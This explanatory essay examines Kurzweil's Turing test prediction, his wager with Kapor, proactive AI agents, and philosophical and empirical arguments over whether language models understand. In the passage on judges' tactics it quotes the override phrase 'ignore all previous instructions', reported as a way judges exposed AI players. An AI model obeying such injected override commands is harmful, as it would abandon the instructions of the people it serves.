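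Across both groups, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with the persona and 36% without it. Benjamin Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models may be able to appear human without being able to work out what that takes. This is a limitation, since a person would not need the persona instructions. But the wins still took more than style, because the model was up against a person in every game, and slang alone wouldn't beat someone who was also chatting naturally.

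The judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%, but tested knowledge and reasoning in only 12%. The judges who did best typed nonsense or tried commands such as "ignore all previous instructions". Questions about human experiences were among the least effective, perhaps because the training data contains so much writing about what people feel.

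Five minutes is a conventional length for these tests, but it wasn't part of Turing's criterion. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the figure comes from his separate prediction about machines around the year 2000. His criterion was whether judges would misidentify a machine as often as they misidentify a man trying to pass for a woman. A longer test is therefore at least as faithful to Turing, and Kurzweil had already agreed to one.

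### The wager with Kapor

Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor in 2002 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The Long Now Foundation administers the wager. According to Kapor in *Bet 1*, the $20,000 stakes go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if he wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules. A committee of three, with one member for each side and one in the middle, picks three judges and three human contestants whom the judges don't know. Each judge chats by text with all three people and the computer, for two hours each. That makes 24 hours of interviews in a single trial. To pass, the computer has to meet two conditions:

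1. At least two of the three judges say it is human.
2. The judges also rank the four contestants from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank has to equal or beat the median rank of at least two of the three people.

The second condition matters because a judge may call all four contestants human. A computer could fool every judge and still fail if they all found it slightly less convincing than the people.

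With only three judges, luck plays a large part. If each judge independently has a probability p of calling the computer human, the chance of meeting the first condition is 3p²(1 − p) + p³. A fairly weak computer with p = 0.3 would meet it in about 22% of trials. Over three trials, the minimum for a session, it would have about a 52% chance of meeting the condition at least once. The general rules don't say how many trials the computer has to win, so the committee would have to choose a number, and that choice could decide the bet.

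In the published tests, as in the wager, judges communicate only by text and compare the computer with real people, and every contestant tries to seem human. The wager's rules also allow invented life stories, so the persona prompt wouldn't be cheating. But Jones and Bergen's longest conversations took 15 minutes, one-eighth of the time the wager requires. Their judges faced one person instead of three and made one choice, whereas the wager requires a verdict on each contestant and a full ranking. No committee had devised precautions against cheating, either. GPT-5's 59% makes a win for Kurzweil more likely, but it doesn't meet either of the wager's conditions.

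Kapor argued that people learn mainly from bodily experience, that most of this knowledge never gets written down, and that a computer trained on books would therefore fail when a smart judge asked about "the quintessentially human". The evidence so far goes against him, because such questions were among the least effective in the five-minute games. He can fairly reply that the judges in those games were students and online workers, few of whom were determined to expose the machine, and that a two-hour test gives a machine much more time to make a mistake.

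The bet remains open. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) recounts that in 2014, after the chatbot Eugene Goostman had supposedly passed the Turing test, Kurzweil posted a transcript and found the program lacking. To his credit, he rejected a claim that would have helped his side. Barnett (2020) asked on the forecasting site Metaculus, in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, whether a computer would pass under the bet's rules in time. The site's forecasters, 525 by a later count, put the chance at 85%.

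### Assistants that act unasked

Kurzweil expected search engines to look out for useful information on their own between 2019 and 2022. Google Now, released in 2012, already did a modest version of this before he made the forecast, showing phone users traffic and weather reports without a request. A fairer test is when software began to notice things that depend on a user's particular circumstances and act on them.

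Meta launched an agent called Muse in early September 2026. It can work in the background to haggle with an insurance company by phone, cancel streaming subscriptions the user no longer uses and look for discounts, according to *OpenAI，将迎战Meta Muse* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news service 财联社. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

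OpenAI followed on 29 September with its own agents, called Dots. Capelouto (2026), in *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor*, reported that they work with the office messaging services Slack and Microsoft Teams. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reported that on 2 December OpenAI extended them to $20-a-month subscribers.

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example close to what Kurzweil described. A Dot detects that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks whether the shop matches lower prices, and starts a refund request once the user approves. This takes the same sort of inference as working out who owns the Volvo, because the Dot has to connect a receipt, an advertisement and the shop's policy, none of which mentions the others.

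These examples come from the company selling the product, and they don't show how often a Dot gets such things right. Both agents also need extensive access to be useful. Parvez (2026) noted in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* that they can read emails, logins and calendar events. On this item, Kurzweil described the product well and was about four years early.

### Kurzweil's later assessments

In the 2022 podcast interview, Kurzweil kept the 2029 date and said that the system that passed the test would probably be a large language model, though one more advanced than the models of the time. He wanted the test to last for hours, with a judge who knows what computers can and can't do, because even an average engineer might not press hard enough. At one point he said it might take "days or weeks". These conditions are stricter than the wager's, which sets two hours and doesn't require expert judges.

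Kurzweil also said that expert opinion had moved toward his forecast. By his account, AI experts polled at a Stanford conference in 1999 had expected success to take about 100 years on average, and a forecast on Metaculus had recently moved from 2042 to roughly his own date. The Metaculus forecast did shift, but anyone can contribute to it, so it isn't a poll of AI experts.

Two years later, in *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil named three remaining gaps. The first was contextual memory, the ability to keep track of how all the ideas in a long conversation or text fit together. The others were common sense and social interaction, including irony and other cues to what people are thinking. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 have since done well at social interaction, at least in 15-minute conversations. A two-hour interview would test contextual memory much more, since a judge could ask in the second hour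 about a detail from the first few minutes.

By 2025 people were describing the forecast more broadly. Leo Laporte, interviewing Kurzweil for the technology podcast network TWiT, introduced him as the man who had predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2029. AGI usually means a machine that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. That goes well beyond holding a conversation, so a computer could pass the test in Kurzweil's bet with Kapor without being AGI.

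## The dispute over whether language models understand, 2013 to 2026

In March 2013, three months after joining Google, Kurzweil accepted Turing's view that a machine whose written conversation is indistinguishable from a person's has shown the full range of human intelligence. This criterion concerns only behaviour, not how the machine produces its replies or whether it has ever seen or felt the things it writes about. If Kurzweil is right, the models that passed for human in 15-minute conversations need only do so for longer and against better judges. Some of his critics think no conversation, however long, could show that a machine understands.

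### Searle's Chinese Room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle published a thought experiment which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he meant as conclusive proof that digital computers can't understand language or think. He asked readers to imagine running a language program by hand. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* sets out the original version, and Searle explained what each part stands for in Scientific American in 1990. In outline, it goes like this:

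1. A man who knows only English sits in a locked room with baskets of Chinese symbols, which are the computer's database.
2. He has a rule book in English, which is the program. It identifies symbols purely by their shapes, so he can follow it without knowing what any of them mean.
3. People outside pass in small bunches of symbols. These are questions in Chinese, though he doesn't know that.
4. He follows the rules and passes other symbols back. To the people outside, they are sensible answers.
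5. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese.

The man has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding. His argument has three premises: programs work only on the form of symbols, minds have thoughts with meaning, and form alone doesn't produce meaning. Searle uses the room to make the third premise convincing.

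Kurzweil answered in the essay "Locked in His Chinese Room". In his view, the man is only the processor, and any understanding belongs to the whole system, including the rules and all the notes he would need to make. Kurzweil compares this to his own brain, which understands English although none of its neurons does. Philosophers call this the systems reply. Searle responded, according to Wikipedia's *Chinese room*, by imagining that the man memorises the rules and does all the work in his head. Searle says the man would still understand no Chinese, even though he would then contain the whole system.

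GPT-3 needs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of its 175 billion parameters, or 350 billion steps, to produce one token. At one step a second, the man in Searle's Chinese room would need about 11,000 years per token, after memorising all the parameters. Most people's intuition that nothing in the room understands Chinese comes from picturing a man with some baskets, and it may not be reliable for a process this large. Searle could fairly reply that more steps of the same kind don't add meaning. The systems reply therefore undermines Searle's proof without showing that the system understands.

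Kurzweil also conceded more to Searle than his criterion suggests. After Searle reviewed *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil wrote in their exchange in The New York Review of Books that "we cannot penetrate subjective experience with objective measurement". A Turing test is an objective measurement, so by his own account passing it would show intelligence but could not prove that the machine experiences anything.

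### Katz and the octopus

Boris Katz, a language researcher at MIT, raised a more practical objection to Kurzweil's Google project in MIT Technology Review in January 2013. Katz's START system answered questions in ordinary English, and its ideas helped IBM build Watson, according to *The man who helped invent virtual assistants thinks they're doomed* (Knight, 2019). A Slashdot post, *Why Ray Kurzweil's Google Project May Be Doomed To Fail* (moon_unit2, 2013), summarised his argument that human intelligence rests on a lifetime of experiencing the world, not just on processing information. One reader replied that people also experience the world by processing information. That is true, but the information a child gets from dropping a cup differs from the information in a sentence about a dropped cup.

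Six years later, Katz was still unimpressed. In the interview with Knight, he called assistants such as Siri and Alexa "so incredibly stupid" and said he felt both proud and almost embarrassed to have helped create them. Chatbots have since become much better at conversation without anything like a childhood, so a lifetime of experience is clearly not necessary for useful answers, though it could still be necessary for understanding.

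In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a system that defines symbols only by other symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Each definition leads to more words the learner doesn't know. Harnad argued that at some point the symbols have to connect to something outside language, a connection called grounding.

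In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller proposed a thought experiment about language models. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the two people. It manages small talk well enough, but when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

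The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends.
2. A language model's training data contains only the words.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from only one of the two things it relates.

The third premise is too strong, because people who can see the world wrote the text, and what they wrote depends on what is there. Suppose a text states that town A is 3 miles from town B, B is 4 miles from town C, and A is 5 miles from C. A reader who has never seen the towns can work out that they form a triangle with a right angle at B, but not which way the triangle faces or where on Earth it is. Text can therefore reveal a great deal about how things are related without settling which things they are.

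The second premise no longer describes the leading models. Many learn from images as well as text, and some act through software and receive the results. A model trained on millions of captioned photographs has some connection between the word "Volvo" and what a Volvo looks like. That weakens the octopus argument, though a photograph doesn't give a model the experience Katz was talking about.

Pictures are of limited help in understanding the sale of John's Volvo. A camera can show Mary driving away in the car, but the scene would look the same if she had borrowed it. Ownership is a social and legal relation, and people learn much of what they know about it through language. The octopus argument is therefore more convincing for words like "bear" and "red" than for "sold" and "owner".

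### How opinion was divided

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, reviewed the arguments around the time ChatGPT was released. Sceptics held that models had learned the form of language without its meaning. A model can use the word "tickle" but has never felt a tickle. In their view, people who think models understand are making the same mistake as the ELIZA users who believed the program understood them. Researchers on the other side pointed to the models' good results on language tests, and some held that a concept's meaning comes from its role among other concepts, which a model can learn from text.

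*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), which Mitchell and Krakauer cited, surveyed researchers in natural language processing in May and June 2022. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 67% agreed for models that also learn from images or from sensors and actions. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure how well a model understands. This last result is awkward for Kurzweil because a Turing test is a text-only test, though the question referred to standard benchmarks, not to conversation with a judge.

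The even split partly reflects who answered the survey. Mitchell and Krakauer gave the number of respondents as 480, but the percentages come from the 327 who had recently published at least two papers in the field, about 5% of those eligible. Americans made up 58% of this group, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main professional association, and 61% of them agreed that a text-only model could understand. Given the overall figure, about 37% of the other respondents agreed. Reweighting the answers to match the association's membership gives 0.35 × 61% + 0.65 × 37%, or about 45%. Respondents were also judging what was possible in principle, not whether any existing model understood.

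In a newer survey, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) asked researchers in several fields about the intelligence of current language systems instead of their understanding. Of the 303 who gave complete responses, 29% considered these systems intelligent. Because the questions differ so much, the drop from 51% to 29% doesn't show that researchers have become more sceptical.

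### Failures that people don't make

A good test score is weak evidence of understanding if a model can get it some other way. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which a model had to choose the statement that fitted an argument. BERT did nearly as well as people, but researchers then found that words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer. When they removed this clue from the test, BERT did no better than random guessing.

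Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that this problem affects any exam designed for people. They describe a concept as a function that marks each possible example as valid or invalid. People get concepts wrong in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake every time, so a few good questions are enough to expose it. If a model's mistakes don't follow human patterns, it can answer all those questions correctly even though its version of the concept is wrong. They call this apparent understanding a "potemkin", after the fake villages of Russian legend.

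To look for potemkins, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. But when asked to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time when writing examples and 40% when editing them. They misjudged whether an example was valid about 27% of the time, which is 55% of the error rate expected from random guessing. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, tried to rhyme "out" with "soft", and then correctly answered that the two words don't rhyme.

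The rhyme is a striking failure, but the percentages depend on the assumption that people who can define a concept can also use it. That is plausible for rhyme schemes but less so for the psychology questions, some of which required the models to spot cognitive biases in Reddit posts, as judged by behavioural scientists. Many students can define the sunk cost fallacy and still miss it in a stranger's account of an argument. The models tested are also much weaker than those of late 2026, so the failure rates may be out of date.

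The thesis *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) reports a similar inconsistency with a simpler example. A model could rate "a person breathing" as plausible and "a dentist breathing" as implausible. This is harder to excuse, because the inference requires only knowing that dentists are people.

### Evidence from inside the models

These studies looked only at the models' answers. Researchers can also examine the numbers inside a model as it works. In an early example from 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer, to predict moves in the board game Othello. Its training data contained only lists of moves, without the board or the rules, but the researchers could still read the state of the board from the model's internal numbers. When they changed those numbers as if a piece had changed colour, the model's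 predictions changed to fit the new board. The experiment showed that predicting a sequence can lead a model to represent the situation the sequence describes, though a board game is far simpler than the world.

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers studied a full language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) recounts one experiment in which the model read about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had pain below her ribs, a headache and high blood pressure. Asked which other symptom to check for, the model suggested visual disturbances. This is a good answer, because her symptoms suggest preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. But the prompt didn't mention preeclampsia, and the model might only have learned that the words for these symptoms often appear together.

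To find out, the researchers trained a second network to reproduce the model's computation using units that each tended to stand for one concept. They then calculated how much each unit contributed to later ones. The main path went from the symptoms to units for preeclampsia, and then to visual disturbances. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia units, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis. This is good evidence that the model reached its answer through an unstated step, though it covers only one prompt and the second network only approximates the original.

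Other results in Queloz and Beckmann's review suggest that models sometimes use one general procedure for questions that look different. When asked which month comes eight months after June, Llama-3.1-8B in effect converts June to 6, adds 8 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. The same 28 neurons do the addition for weekdays, hours and plain numbers. But a version of GPT-2 trained to classify film reviews relied partly on which actors the reviews named, and often changed its classification when researchers swapped one name for another. A model can therefore reach a correct answer through a sound procedure or a shortcut, and researchers can tell which only by examining the inside of the model.

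Queloz and Beckmann use this difference to define understanding. On their account, a model understands what it is doing in a given case if it contains mechanisms that match the structure of the subject, applies them correctly to the case, and uses them to determine its answer. These mechanisms can be scattered through the network. Queloz and Beckmann therefore read the potemkin results differently. GPT-4o may have had the mechanisms it needed to write the poem but failed to use them, and its answers alone can't show whether this happened.

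Researchers have reached different conclusions about the same model of taxi routes. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a small transformer on the turns taken by taxis in Manhattan. It nearly always produced legal turns, but its routes implied impossible streets and it coped badly with detours. They concluded that it was very far from having learned the true street map. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later recovered an accurate map from inside the model and traced its errors to the mechanism that tracks the taxi's position, so the model represented Manhattan but could still go wrong on an unusual route.

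On the sceptical side, *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that models often struggle to use new information from a prompt. They can represent how a set of items is arranged, for example along a line, but have trouble using that arrangement in a further task. The leading reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, did much better than freely downloadable ones but didn't solve the task completely. This is worrying for anyone relying on a model, because documents are full of facts that a model has to learn from the page and then apply.

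### The Volvo sale under four standards

The two sides often mean different things by "understanding." *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that there are several accounts of machine understanding, and that a language model may not meet one that requires a satisfactory internal model of the world. Kurzweil's example of the red Volvo makes the differences clearer.

| Standard | What it requires when John sells Mary his Volvo | Who requires it |
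|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Naming Mary as the owner | Kurzweil and Turing, as part of a conversation |
| Right answers when wording and facts change | Telling a sale from a loan or a cancelled sale | Mancoridis and colleagues; Kurzweil, if the judge is demanding |
| Internal representation | Something inside the model that stands for the change of owner and controls its answers | Queloz and Beckmann |
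| Experience | Having owned things and parted with them | Katz, on a strict reading |

Leading chatbots meet the standard of giving a right answer. A crude program could also meet it by always naming the person after the word "to", but it would wrongly name Mary as the owner if John only lent the car to Mary.

Testing sentences in pairs would catch this. Suppose each pair has one sentence about a sale and one about a loan, with otherwise identical wording. The crude rule gets 50% of the sentences right, but it scores zero if a program earns a point only for getting both sentences in a pair right. A thorough test would also include a sale that falls through, a buyer who resells the car, and questions about who has to insure it. The potemkin study and the dentist example show that models have failed this standard with other concepts, but not how often the best models of late 2026 would fail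 with sales.

The internal studies described here traced diagnoses, sums and street maps, but not changes of ownership. A similar experiment could look for units that become active when the car becomes Mary's and suppress them. If the model represents the sale, its answers about who may sell the car, who insures it and who loses out if it's stolen should all change. If only one answer changes, the model probably handles the questions separately. The preeclampsia experiment makes it plausible that a model would pass this test, but doesn't guarantee it.

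Experience is the hardest standard to apply fairly. Many people who have never owned or sold a car still understand the sentence, so a sensible version of the standard can't require experience of that particular transaction. It might require having wanted, owned and given up things of some kind, which a model can't get from any amount of text. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) similarly credits current models with substantial functional understanding in limited areas, but not with the experiential understanding that people have.

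Bender and Koller's position falls between the last two standards, since they require a connection between words and the world but not a human life. A model trained on images and actions might meet their requirement. Searle's position is stricter than any of the four. He argued that adding cameras and motors to a computer would only give it more symbols to process, so even a robot that had bought and sold Volvos would not, in his view, understand the sale just by running its program.
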